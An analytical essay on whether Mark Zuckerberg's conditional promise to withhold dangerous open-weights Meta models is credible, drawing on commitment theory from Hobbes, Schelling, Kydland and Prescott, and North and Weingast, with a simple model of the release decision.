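# The credibility of Mark Zuckerberg's promise to stop open-weights release if AI models become dangerous

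## Open weights and what Zuckerberg promised

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and runs its parent company, Meta. Since 2023, Meta has released many of its large AI models for anyone to download for free and run on their own machines. Few executives have defended this practice as loudly as Zuckerberg, but he said in 2024 that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed in a way that made releasing it irresponsible.

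The limit matters because a company cannot take a model back once other people have copies, and because the decision at Meta rests largely with Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes. It may matter soon. In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, the technology journalist Alex Heath (2026) reported that Zuckerberg published his longest statement on AI that August because Meta believed it was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values before those models arrived.

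### What a release gives away

A trained AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, which engineers call weights or parameters, until the network they define predicts text well, and whatever the model can do afterwards depends on them. The Llama 3 models that Meta was building in April 2024 had 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, a common storage format, the smallest comes to about 16 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The largest comes to about 810 gigabytes, which is a portable hard drive. (Running it takes much more expensive equipment than storing it.)

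A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API), as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do with their most advanced models. Or it can release the model with "open weights", which means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, inspect and modify the model (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Zuckerberg calls this "open source", but that term is contentious. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, the Open Source Initiative objected in 2023 that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it. Later Llama licences still required companies with more than 700 million users to ask Meta first.

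A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse a request, fix a flaw for every user at once, close an account or switch the model off. Zuckerberg recommends open models to developers because they remove that control. In *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (Stratechery, April 2025), he complained that API providers can change their product overnight or decline queries they dislike, and said developers want something "that no one is going to take away from them".

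That selling point becomes a problem if a model is dangerous. Once someone has downloaded a copy, it keeps working without any connection to Meta, even if Meta deletes its own download page. The holder can also share the copy or retrain it. Much of what makes a chatbot decline harmful requests comes from a late stage of training called fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can undo with more fine-tuning. If Meta later publishes a safer version, only people who want it will install it. A company can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to release it, so a promise to stop is worth something only if it takes effect before the first download.

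Meta launched its Llama family of models in February 2023 and had reached Llama 4 by April 2025. Its new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, then built the Muse family, starting with Muse Spark, which Meta kept closed when it launched in April 2026. In August, Meta released the weights of a small Muse model, Muse Glimmer, and announced that the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) describes Muse Glimmer's licence as permissive.

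### The statements, from 2024 to 2026

Predictions, intentions, conditional promises and policies are easy to mistake for one another. Someone whose prediction fails was wrong but hasn't broken a promise. Someone who states an intention reports a plan, which they may honestly change. Someone who makes a conditional promise goes further, giving other people grounds to rely on a particular act if a particular condition, the trigger, is met. An organisation has a policy once it has written down the test, who applies it and what follows, so that the same rule covers the next case until somebody formally changes it.

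Zuckerberg came closest to a promise in April 2024, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg* at the launch of the first Llama 3 models. He said that nobody should be dogmatic about how they plan to develop AI, and that although Meta was very much in favour of open source, he had not committed to releasing everything. If a model's abilities ever went through a "qualitative change" and "we feel like it's not responsible" to release the weights, he said, "then we won't". He added that all of this was very difficult to predict.

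When his host asked which change would make Meta stop releasing weights, Zuckerberg found it hard to answer in the abstract. He compared the question to social media, where Meta had ended up with 18 or 19 categories of harm that it could not have listed in advance. He then shifted the test from what a model does to what Meta could do about it: "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that". The host gave the example of a model that could look at a failed smallpox culture and explain what to change. If Meta relied on fine-tuning to prevent this, the host said, anyone with the weights could remove the safeguard. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, adding that people acting in bad faith would "try to strip out all the bad stuff" and that he did think that was an issue.

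Later in the same conversation, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework, as other labs did, naming a concrete finding that would rule out open release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but then turned to fraud and violence, which he thought were more pressing harms for the current models and probably the next generation or two. Meta has since published a safety framework with risk thresholds. Patel also asked whether Zuckerberg would give away a model that had cost $10 billion if it were totally safe, and he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

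Zuckerberg's statement is worded as a conditional promise: if this, then we won't. But he said it while explaining what he had *not* committed himself to, and a developer who builds on Llama could reasonably take it as a warning that the supply might end. Fortune (2025) read it that way, reporting that he had left himself "some wiggle room". If it was a promise, he owes the public a refusal in certain circumstances, whereas a warning only preserves his right to refuse, and nobody can complain if he never uses it. The words support either reading, and I can't see that the surrounding conversation settles it, though the ease with which he granted Patel's objections suggests he was thinking aloud more than making a commitment.

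Three months later Zuckerberg published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". In the passages quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he makes arguments and predictions. He wrote that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives" because, if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. He also argued that opening any one model would not give rivals a massive advantage.

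In April 2025, around Meta's first conference for Llama developers, Zuckerberg gave two long interviews in which open release came up chiefly as a question of business and control. He told Stratechery that the decision to open a model is "downstream from the decision to build it", meaning that Meta builds models for its own products and shares them afterwards. In a second conversation with Patel, in another episode titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said Meta would have to "reevaluate the strategy" if its licence started driving developers to other open models. That condition concerns adoption, not danger. He also doubted that rival companies would stay open if Meta stopped, because their earlier conduct had shown their "revealed preference". Past conduct is a sensible test of a company's commitment to openness, and it is just as useful for judging a promise of restraint.

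Zuckerberg's tone changed on 30 July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter from Meta. He wrote that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". This is a vague statement of intent, because being careful is compatible with releasing everything or nothing.

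An analyst asked him about it on a call that same day (Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg said the company's thinking hadn't particularly changed, and that it had always opened some models and kept others closed. Before mentioning safety, he gave two reasons for holding a model back: some were becoming too big for most outsiders to use, and sharing those might end up "primarily helping competitors". Engadget found this notably different from the 2024 essay, and it does differ on competition. It looks more consistent with the 2024 podcast, where he had also said he would open a model as long as doing so helped Meta.

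On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg signed Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words, most of it an argument for spreading AI widely. He announced that Meta would resume releasing some open models. On biological and chemical weapons, he wrote that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy to appropriately mitigate the risk". He used similar language about AI systems that improve themselves, writing that all labs should watch such a system's objectives, and should coordinate and adjust at any indication of harmful behaviour. He did not write in either place that Meta would stop releasing weights. He did pledge to give Meta's independent directors a say over the safety criteria for releases, which is a step towards a policy.

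A month later, Heath interviewed Zuckerberg again for the Sources podcast. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he used "quite dangerous" to describe labs training more advanced models and then not releasing them. He also said of Meta, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

| Statement | Trigger | Who judges | What Meta would do | To whom | Kind |
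|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, interview with Patel | A "qualitative change" in capability that makes release feel irresponsible | Meta ("we feel") | Keep that model back | Podcast listeners | Conditional promise, or a reserved right |
| July 2024, essay | None stated | Nobody | Go on releasing | Developers and the public | Prediction |
| April 2025, second interview with Patel | A licence that puts developers off | Meta | Reconsider its strategy | Podcast listeners | Intention |
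| July 2025, letter | "Novel safety concerns" | Meta ("we choose") | Take care over what it opens | The public | Intention |
| July 2025, earnings call | Size, help to competitors, safety | Meta | Open some models, keep others | Investors | Prediction |
| August 2026, essay | "Harmful examples" in biology or chemistry | An unspecified "we" | Adjust its strategy | The public | Intention at most |
| September 2026, Sources interview | None stated | Nobody | Open some models, keep others | Podcast listeners | Description of current practice |

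Only the first row has both a trigger tied to danger and a definite act. The second column changes most over time, from something a model can do to something people have already done with it. The third hardly changes. Whenever there is something to judge, the judge is Meta or a "we" that could be Meta, and Zuckerberg has given no outsider a part in deciding whether the condition has been met. Nobody in the fifth column, such as podcast listeners, is in a position to hold him to his promise, whereas a named regulator or business partner could ask whether he had kept a promise made to them.

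### What would count as breaking it

Taken literally, Zuckerberg's 2024 promise is very hard to break, because he would have to conclude that releasing a model was irresponsible and then release it anyway. Outsiders could establish that only with internal evidence, such as a test report, a memo or an employee's testimony. If Meta never reaches that conclusion, it never breaks the promise, however dangerous the model turns out to be. For example, if every independent biologist who examined a model thought releasing it was reckless, and Zuckerberg sincerely disagreed, he could release it without breaking his promise, though he would have shown bad, perhaps terrible, judgement.

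The rest of the interview allows a stricter reading. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would look at the behaviours it and other researchers were observing and what it could mitigate, and "then we'll make our assessment on whether we can make it open source". That commits Meta at least to carrying out an assessment. Releasing a much more capable model without one would break the commitment, and outsiders could sometimes detect this because Meta would have no results to show.

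Much then depends on what Meta accepts as mitigation. In the smallpox example, Meta's tests might find that the model really can give that help, but that fine-tuning makes it refuse. On Meta's servers, the refusal stays in place and Meta can watch for people trying to get around it. In an open release, as Zuckerberg himself admitted, some people will remove it. Releasing the model would therefore break the promise if mitigation has to withstand such tampering, but not if the model only has to refuse as shipped. Zuckerberg accepted the premise of the stricter standard in conversation but never adopted the standard itself, and that is a good place to start for a critic who wants to hold him to something.

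Zuckerberg spoke of not opening "it", the model in question, and said nothing about smaller models made from it. Engineers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, Zuckerberg roughly estimated that this captures 90 or 95 per cent of the large model's intelligence at a tenth of the size. Nolan reported that Meta trained its open Muse Glimmer by distillation from its closed Muse Spark, though nothing suggests that Glimmer is dangerous. Meta could therefore keep to the wording of the promise by withholding a dangerous model, yet release much of its ability in a smaller one.

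Keeping a model closed doesn't break Zuckerberg's promise, since he never promised to release every model openly. But he has given commercial as well as safety reasons for withholding models, so a closed model counts in his favour only if there is evidence that he withheld it because it was dangerous.

### Why he thinks concentration is the greater danger

Zuckerberg has a serious argument for open release that bears directly on when he would stop, and he was making it well before the 2026 essay. In 2024 he asked Patel to imagine someone who travels back a year or two knowing every security hole found since. That person could break into almost anything. A highly capable AI might give its owner the same power, and if only one untrustworthy government or company had it, nobody could resist. If everyone had it, banks and hospitals would find and repair the holes first. He said concentrated AI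 could be as dangerous as widespread AI, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy actor with a very strong AI than about an AI system itself doing something bad.

The essay that Meta published in 2026 extends this to most of social life. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he would win cases he ought to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg argues that safety has to come from many people and institutions, each with capable AI, checking one another. He doesn't think a lab could solve the problem by building one benevolent superintelligence, because people want incompatible things and any single system would have to favour some over others. He expects defenders such as the police and the military to have an advantage, because they can run the same models on far more computing power. From this point of view, he writes, the most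 dangerous scenario is leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

Much of this is right, or at least hard to dismiss. Concentrated power has a bad record, and a company that withholds a model for safety has something nobody else has. The weak point is the assumption that defence keeps pace with attack when both sides get the same tool. That is plausible for software, where one repair can reach millions of machines in a day. When Patel asked whether biological weapons work like that, Zuckerberg said he didn't know that everything in the world did, and that a sufficiently bad actor with no AI to balance them could be a risk. His later answer is to control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Both would help, but they are work for governments, and a model could be openly released before that work was done. He also observes that harmful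 compounds have been available for decades and that attacks have been rare. That is fair, but attacks may be rare partly because they take expertise, which a capable model supplies.

Other critics oppose building superintelligence at all. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and called on governments to help bring about a pause. He wants controllable tools instead of superintelligence, no matter who holds it, whereas Zuckerberg assumes that somebody will build it and considers only who gets to use it.

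The argument also supports open weights less directly than Zuckerberg's rhetoric suggests, because a company can distribute AI widely without releasing the weights. Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, runs on Meta's machines, and Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* quotes him doubting that billions of people will ever set up a powerful computer at home to run their own. So he could stop releasing weights, keep serving the model to everyone, and say with some justification that he was still distributing it. That would let him keep the 2024 promise without giving up his philosophy. But Meta would then be one of the few labs controlling very capable AI, which is the situation he says worries him most.

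The 2026 argument changes how Zuckerberg would decide whether to stop. On a plain reading of the 2024 promise, Meta considers the harm a release could cause and stops if it is too great. On the 2026 view, Meta must compare that harm with the harm of *not* releasing, which also grows with capability, because the stronger a model is, the worse it is for only a few people to have it. A leap in ability increases both harms, so it is no longer a reason to stop by itself. Zuckerberg also writes that delaying American releases by even a month could give up the country's lead, and that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger and longer-lasting problem for national security than any specific issue along the way. He allows that with a lead of more than a few months, taking extra time over new risks might be safer.

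In 2024 Zuckerberg described a judgement about what it would be responsible to release. By 2026 he was writing that keeping powerful models back is the dangerous course, however much a lab "rationalizes" it in terms of responsibility and safety. He was talking about labs that keep a model entirely to themselves, which is different from serving it from Meta's machines. Even so, someone inside Meta who wanted to withhold a model's weights would now have to argue in terms the chief executive has publicly encouraged people to distrust. For biology and chemistry, the trigger he has offered instead is that harmful examples begin to emerge. That could work for a model on Meta's own servers, because Meta can tighten access when it finds the first case, but with an open model the people responsible for that case would already have the weights.

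## What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible if its maker will have sufficient reason to keep it when the time comes. Even if Zuckerberg had been much more precise in 2024 and said that Meta would never publish the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making smallpox, his listeners would still have had to guess what he would do once Meta built one. Sincerity at the start doesn't guarantee that a promise will be kept, because people's reasons change. The prospect of losing a fortune by breaking his word may make a cynic more reliable than an idealist who has nothing to lose.

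Most of the theory concerns monarchs, governments and central banks. They are useful comparisons for a controlling founder because they too can often rewrite the rules they have announced.

### Who can let the promiser off

Thomas Hobbes described the problem in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Civil Laws*, he argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since anyone who can free himself whenever he likes is already free.

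The sovereign may not need to repeal a law to escape it. Hobbes wrote that every law needs interpreting and that the final interpretation belongs to the sovereign, who can give a difficult passage whatever meaning he chooses. Long custom doesn't bind him either, since it has the force of law only while he stays silent about it. By the same reasoning, a company policy wouldn't bind a chief executive who can amend it. Neither would a word like "irresponsible" if he decides what it means, or a habit of withholding risky models if he can end it.

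This is a sound account of legal obligation, but it doesn't settle what people will do. Governments set up independent central banks and fixed exchange rates by decree and could abolish them the same way, yet they have often made great sacrifices to keep them. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (2003) explains this by audience costs, the punishment a ruler faces for breaking a commitment when an audience is watching and able to punish him. She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. The two at dinner could easily disagree later about what anyone promised, whereas a wedding makes the promise clear, and everyone the couple knows will notice if one of them leaves.

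So a founder may be free to break his promise and still face consequences for breaking it. Hobbes's argument shows that someone other than the founder must impose those consequences.

A person can gain by accepting a penalty for breaking their word. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him, from a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by limiting his own options, and he doesn't have to deceive the seller, because the bet makes it true that he won't pay more than $16,000.

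The arrangement has a weakness that matters a great deal for corporate promises. The seller can offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to cancel it. The holder collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he may well agree. The bet therefore binds only if the holder refuses to cancel it. Schelling suggested that a firm might specialise in holding such contracts, with a business that depended on never renegotiating one.

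He also observed that companies have a legal "right" to be sued. This right lets a company make promises that others can rely on. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side would have only its word.

### Why the best plan changes

A person can make a plan in good faith, learn nothing new, keep the same values, and still have good reason to abandon the plan later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of its examples, a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain, so it announces that it will not build dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the army engineers then put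 up the levees.

In the example, people choose their first-period actions, x₁, partly by guessing the second-period policy, π₂. A planner who sets π₂ in advance takes this influence into account, while one who waits until the second period ignores it because people have already acted. The two planners will choose the same policy only if expectations of π₂ have no effect on x₁, or if x₁ makes no difference to how well things turn out.

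Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation, where it had the most influence. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation), where λ is a positive constant. Once firms and workers have set wages based on the inflation they expect, a central bank that does what is best at the time will create a little extra inflation to reduce unemployment. But firms and workers anticipate this and build the extra inflation into wages. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation on average, so the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment.

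Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that this problem had been surprising because it arises even in a society of identical households with nothing to quarrel about, not just under a greedy despot. Doubting a promise therefore doesn't require a low opinion of the person who made it. Kydland and Prescott said that their case against discretion did not assume that policymakers were "stupid or evil".

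A promise is less credible when the person making it can profit by breaking it. James I of England raised money by selling the hereditary title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, report that he soon cut the price and sold more, and that by 1622 a baronetcy cost £220. The promise persuaded the first buyers to pay, but after they had paid, James could raise more money by selling extra titles at their expense.

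### A model of the release decision

Suppose that the trigger has arrived. Meta has tested a model, found it dangerous, and can either publish the weights or keep them. In a very simple model, the founder publishes if

**G > sH + K**

G is what Zuckerberg gains by publishing a model instead of withholding it. H is the expected harm to everyone, minus any good the release does for other people. He bears a share s of H. That share includes his own losses and any weight he gives to other people's losses. K is everything he expects to lose by breaking the promise.

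Suppose, for illustration, that G is $4 billion and that the release has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which makes H $100 billion. If s is 2 per cent, Zuckerberg counts that harm as $2 billion. With no breach cost, he publishes because his gain exceeds $2 billion, even though the expected harm is twenty-five times his gain. K must be at least $2 billion to stop him.

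Zuckerberg's promise is time-inconsistent if he would want to commit to it when he makes it but would break it when the trigger arrives. Suppose being believed would be worth $3 billion to him, because legislators would leave Meta alone and cautious researchers would agree to work there. Keeping the promise later would cost him $2 billion, which is the $4 billion he forgoes minus the $2 billion of harm he avoids. He would come out $1 billion ahead, so he ought to want this trade. But by the time the trigger arrives, he already has the $3 billion whatever he does next, so he publishes. Legislators and researchers who can work this out won't believe him, and he never gets the $3 billion. A breach cost of $2 billion would leave him better off by making the promise credible. If being believed were worth only $1 billion to him, however, he would have no selfish reason to accept a binding promise,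 and somebody else would have to impose it.

The breach cost K depends on whether anyone finds out about the breach. If p is the chance that someone does, and L is what Zuckerberg then loses, K = p × L. The table gives the smallest L that would stop him from breaking the promise, with G still at $4 billion and H at $100 billion.

| Share of harm he bears (s) | Discovery certain | 50% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
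|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4bn | $8bn | $40bn | $400bn |
| 1% | $3bn | $6bn | $30bn | $300bn |
| 2% | $2bn | $4bn | $20bn | $200bn |
| 3% | $1bn | $2bn | $10bn | $100bn |
| 4% | none | none | none | none |

If he bears 4 per cent of the harm, no penalty is needed, because his share of the harm is as large as his gain. If he bears less, the penalty needed rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely. At a 1 per cent chance of discovery, it is more than almost anybody has to lose.

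A breach cost that is big enough today may also be too small later. If a more capable model doubles both the gain and the harm, the gap between G and sH doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion. A breach cost fixed at $2 billion would then cover only half the gap, even though nobody's character or values had changed.

A founder's promise to withhold a model can be credible for broadly three reasons. Withholding it may already be in his interest, he may need to protect his reputation, or someone else may make the decision.

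### Interests that already favour keeping it

A promise is easiest to believe when keeping it requires no sacrifice. If G is less than sH, the founder will withhold the weights even without a promise. This may describe Meta better than its critics allow. If sharing the largest models would mostly help competitors, as Zuckerberg has suggested, then G for those models could be close to zero, or negative.

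But a promise that rests on Zuckerberg's interests lasts only as long as those interests do. Meta's gain from releasing weights, G, would rise if Meta fell behind and needed outside developers again, or if a rival's open model began to draw them away. The models Meta has already kept closed are weak evidence that it would keep the promise, unless it gave up a lot by not releasing them.

A strong enough conscience, which the model represents as a larger s, could make the founder keep his promise. In the example above, he would hold back if he gave other people's losses at least a twenty-fifth of the weight he gave his own gain. This works only if he agrees that the AI model is dangerous, because his decision depends on his own estimate of H. If he thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent, H in the same example falls to $25 billion and the necessary breach cost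 rises from $2 billion to $3.5 billion.

Zuckerberg's 2026 argument about concentrated power could push his estimate of H below zero. Suppose he believes that publishing would do $50 billion more good than harm. At a share of 2 per cent, his concern for others adds $1 billion to his incentive to publish, and it would take a breach cost of $5 billion to stop him. At a share of 10 per cent, it would take $9 billion. If he is sincerely wrong about what would help humanity, caring more about it makes him harder to stop, so good character can't replace an outside check on H.

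### Reputation

A founder who will need people's trust again has a reason to keep his word now. Game theorists model this as a repeated game in which one betrayal ends profitable cooperation. In many simple versions, the prospect of future dealings is enough to keep everyone honest. For example, a king who wants more loans will repay his lenders so that they lend to him again.

North and Weingast wrote that very few rulers in history kept themselves honest in this way. The Stuart kings of England treated their lenders terribly even though they badly needed future loans. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year. A year later he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent, and repaid the principal only in 1628.

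North and Weingast's explanation is that a ruler whose survival is at stake cares much less about the future. Wars were becoming more expensive, and a king who might lose his throne this year would not give up much for a good credit rating in ten years' time. Suppose a reputation for restraint is worth $250 million a year to a founder, indefinitely. If he discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, that reputation is worth $2.5 billion today, enough to hold him to the promise in the example. At 25 per cent it is worth only $1 billion, so he releases the weights. People who believe that the next year or two will settle who leads in AI have a very high discount rate, and Zuckerberg's fear of even a month's delay suggests that he does too.

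Concern for reputation also weakens once the promiser no longer needs the people he would offend by breaking his word. North and Weingast cite two medieval kings who seized their financiers' wealth after richer sources of money appeared. Edward I of England took the property of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances.

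A promise's credibility also depends on who would punish the promiser for breaking it. Lohmann argues that a government choosing between monetary institutions is in effect choosing who will punish it. Voters in a small country notice a devaluation and may throw the government out, whereas only specialists notice a missed target for the money supply. Outside developers are probably the people who follow Meta's releases most closely, and most of them want the weights. Zuckerberg's reputation with them depends on openness, so it would push him towards publishing even once models became dangerous. The people who would punish him for publishing are a different audience, such as legislators and safety researchers.

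The audience for a promise must be able to tell if it is broken. Schelling noted that a person can stake his reputation on a promise only if others will learn both what he promised and what he did. His example of a failure is an American agency that announced in 1950 that it would give more aid to Marshall Plan countries with sound policies and less to the others. The agency had not yet set the basic allotments, which were partly a matter of judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to withhold a model if releasing it would be irresponsible has the same defect, because outsiders may not know when that condition has been met.

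Schelling recommended attaching the commitment to something visible, even if it isn't what anyone cares about most. A government that wants to stop shootings may have to penalise carrying a gun. A founder might similarly promise to publish an outside laboratory's test results thirty days before releasing any weights. The results could still be wrong, but everyone would know whether he had published them. Schelling also warned against loopholes, because if a limit is vague, the other side will expect the promiser to argue his way out when keeping his word becomes painful.

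Schelling also recommended splitting a large undertaking into small ones. Two people who each want the other to give a million dollars to the Red Cross may not trust each other to give the whole sum, but they can take turns giving a little. Each instalment tests the other's good faith at little risk, and anyone who cheats loses all the other's later instalments. Open releases come in a series, so a company could build a record in this way.

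A record of kept promises would reveal less than it seems to. A founder who kept his word when it cost him $50 million has not shown what he will do when it costs $4 billion. People also can't rely on learning from experience in the case they worry about most, because a single release could do the damage.

Deterrence is also harder when the danger is a small chance of a very large disaster. In the example, ninety-nine releases out of a hundred cause no catastrophe. If the public would discover the breach only through a catastrophe, then p is 1 per cent, and the loss needed to deter the founder is $200 billion. In the other ninety-nine cases he appears to have been right and his critics look foolish, so a reckless release will usually improve his reputation.

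### Giving the decision to someone else

If neither interest nor reputation is enough to make the promise credible, someone other than the founder can control the decision. Schelling describes a buyer whose board of directors has authorized him to pay no more than $16,000. If the board can't meet again for several months, the seller gains nothing by pressing him for more.

The best-known historical case is the settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Under the earlier Stuarts, the Crown could make new rules by proclamation, and it paid the judges and could dismiss them. The chief justices Coke and Crew lost their posts for ruling against the Crown. According to North and Weingast, the same rule has quite different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's assent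 to change the terms of a loan. Parliament alone could raise new taxes, and it gained the right to audit government spending. Judges kept their posts as long as they behaved well. From 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

Parliament represented people with wealth, many of whom stood to lose if the Crown defaulted, so it had reason to use its veto even if it wasn't virtuous. The threat of removing the king was believable because two kings had lost their thrones within living memory. The king also benefited, because Parliament voted him enough tax revenue for a major war against France. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, because each of the main parties has an incentive to stick to it afterwards.

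The evidence comes from the loan market. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from as high as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders were offering far more money at lower rates, which suggests they had come to trust the government.

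*Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) is more sceptical. It found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved together with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. The paper concluded that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. These findings don't refute the logic of the veto or explain the great increase in borrowing, but they weaken the claim that lenders quickly recognised a binding promise. Outsiders might likewise take years to believe a founder's promise, even if it were properly binding.

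The usual image for binding oneself in advance is Ulysses, who had his crew lash him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story famous among social scientists with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Many writers had thought of constitutions in the same way, as a people's protection against its own future folly. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes Spinoza on the kings of Persia, who were worshipped as gods but could not repeal a law once they had made it.

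By then Elster had come to doubt the comparison. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He added that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

The events of 1688 support Seip. Parliament gained its veto because the Crown's opponents had thrown out one king and set terms for the next, not because the Crown offered it. If the same holds for companies, a founder is unlikely to bind himself unless others can force him to or offer him something in exchange. He may also accept a rule more readily if it binds his rivals too, because part of G is the ground he would lose by holding back while they went ahead.

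Handing a decision to someone else achieves little if the founder can still talk to that person, dismiss them, cut their budget or control which test results they see. Ulysses told his men in advance to ignore him, and the wax in their ears mattered as much as the rope that held him, because it kept them from hearing him change his mind. The Stuart kings had judges, but could dismiss them. A delegate who owns a lot of the company's stock, or who hopes to keep working there, may also weigh the decision as the founder would and reach the same answer.

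### The case against binding

Spinoza took his Persian example from the sixth chapter of the Book of Daniel, which shows how an unchangeable law can do harm. King Darius's officials, knowing that Daniel prays every day, persuade the king to decree that for thirty days anyone who prays to any god or man but him will be thrown to the lions. Darius tries until sunset to save Daniel, but he can't change his own law and sends him to the lions' den, where only a miracle saves him.

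A binding promise about AI could go wrong in the same way. Whoever drafts it has to name the danger in advance, which Zuckerberg understandably found hard. A test result that looks alarming one year may look trivial the next, because good defences have arrived or because ten other models already have the same capability. Lohmann calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that people know neither the probabilities nor, as yet, which variables will matter. She concludes that we should design institutions assuming that our present theories may be wrong.

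Handing the decision to a cautious outsider also has a drawback, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff (1985) analyzed for central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*. He showed that a society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the society does, because people then expect less inflation and get less. But when a large shock hits the economy, this banker does too little about employment. Rogoff found that the ideal appointee gives inflation more weight than society does but still gives some weight to employment.

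For open weights, the equivalent of Rogoff's conservative central banker might be a safety committee whose members own no Meta stock. They would gain nothing from a release and be blamed if it went badly, so they would refuse to release a model with $100 billion of expected harm. But they would also have little reason to approve one with $1 million of expected harm and large benefits for hospitals. On Rogoff's reasoning, the members should be more cautious than the public, to offset the founder's temptation to release, but should still have some reason to care about the benefits lost when they refuse.

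A central bank that sets the wrong interest rate, however, can change it next month, whereas Meta cannot take back model weights once it has released them. Releasing weights therefore calls for more caution than setting rates. Zuckerberg would reply that delay also does damage. Sometimes it will, but the damage from a month's delay would have to be very large to compare with that from a mistaken release that nobody can undo.

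Kydland and Prescott answered the charge of rigidity by proposing rules simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, Congress might pass monetary rules that took effect only after two years. The delay removes the temptation to rewrite a rule to suit the decision at hand. But Meta went from the first Llama to Llama 4 in little more than two years, so with that delay, a rule written for one generation of models would have governed the next three. A delay of a few months might be enough, if it were longer than Meta would be willing to hold back a finished model.

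Another answer is the escape clause, which lets the promiser out in exceptional circumstances, usually with a penalty. A government might keep the power to overrule its central bank but have to do so publicly and suffer for it. The bank can then set policy freely in ordinary times, but knows that it must give way in a real crisis. How large the penalty should be is a matter of judgement. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that stronger commitments are more damaging to abandon, and that this is a key reason policymakers avoid them. A founder's refusal to accept a severe penalty therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether he plans to break his promise or is just worried about a future he can't foresee.

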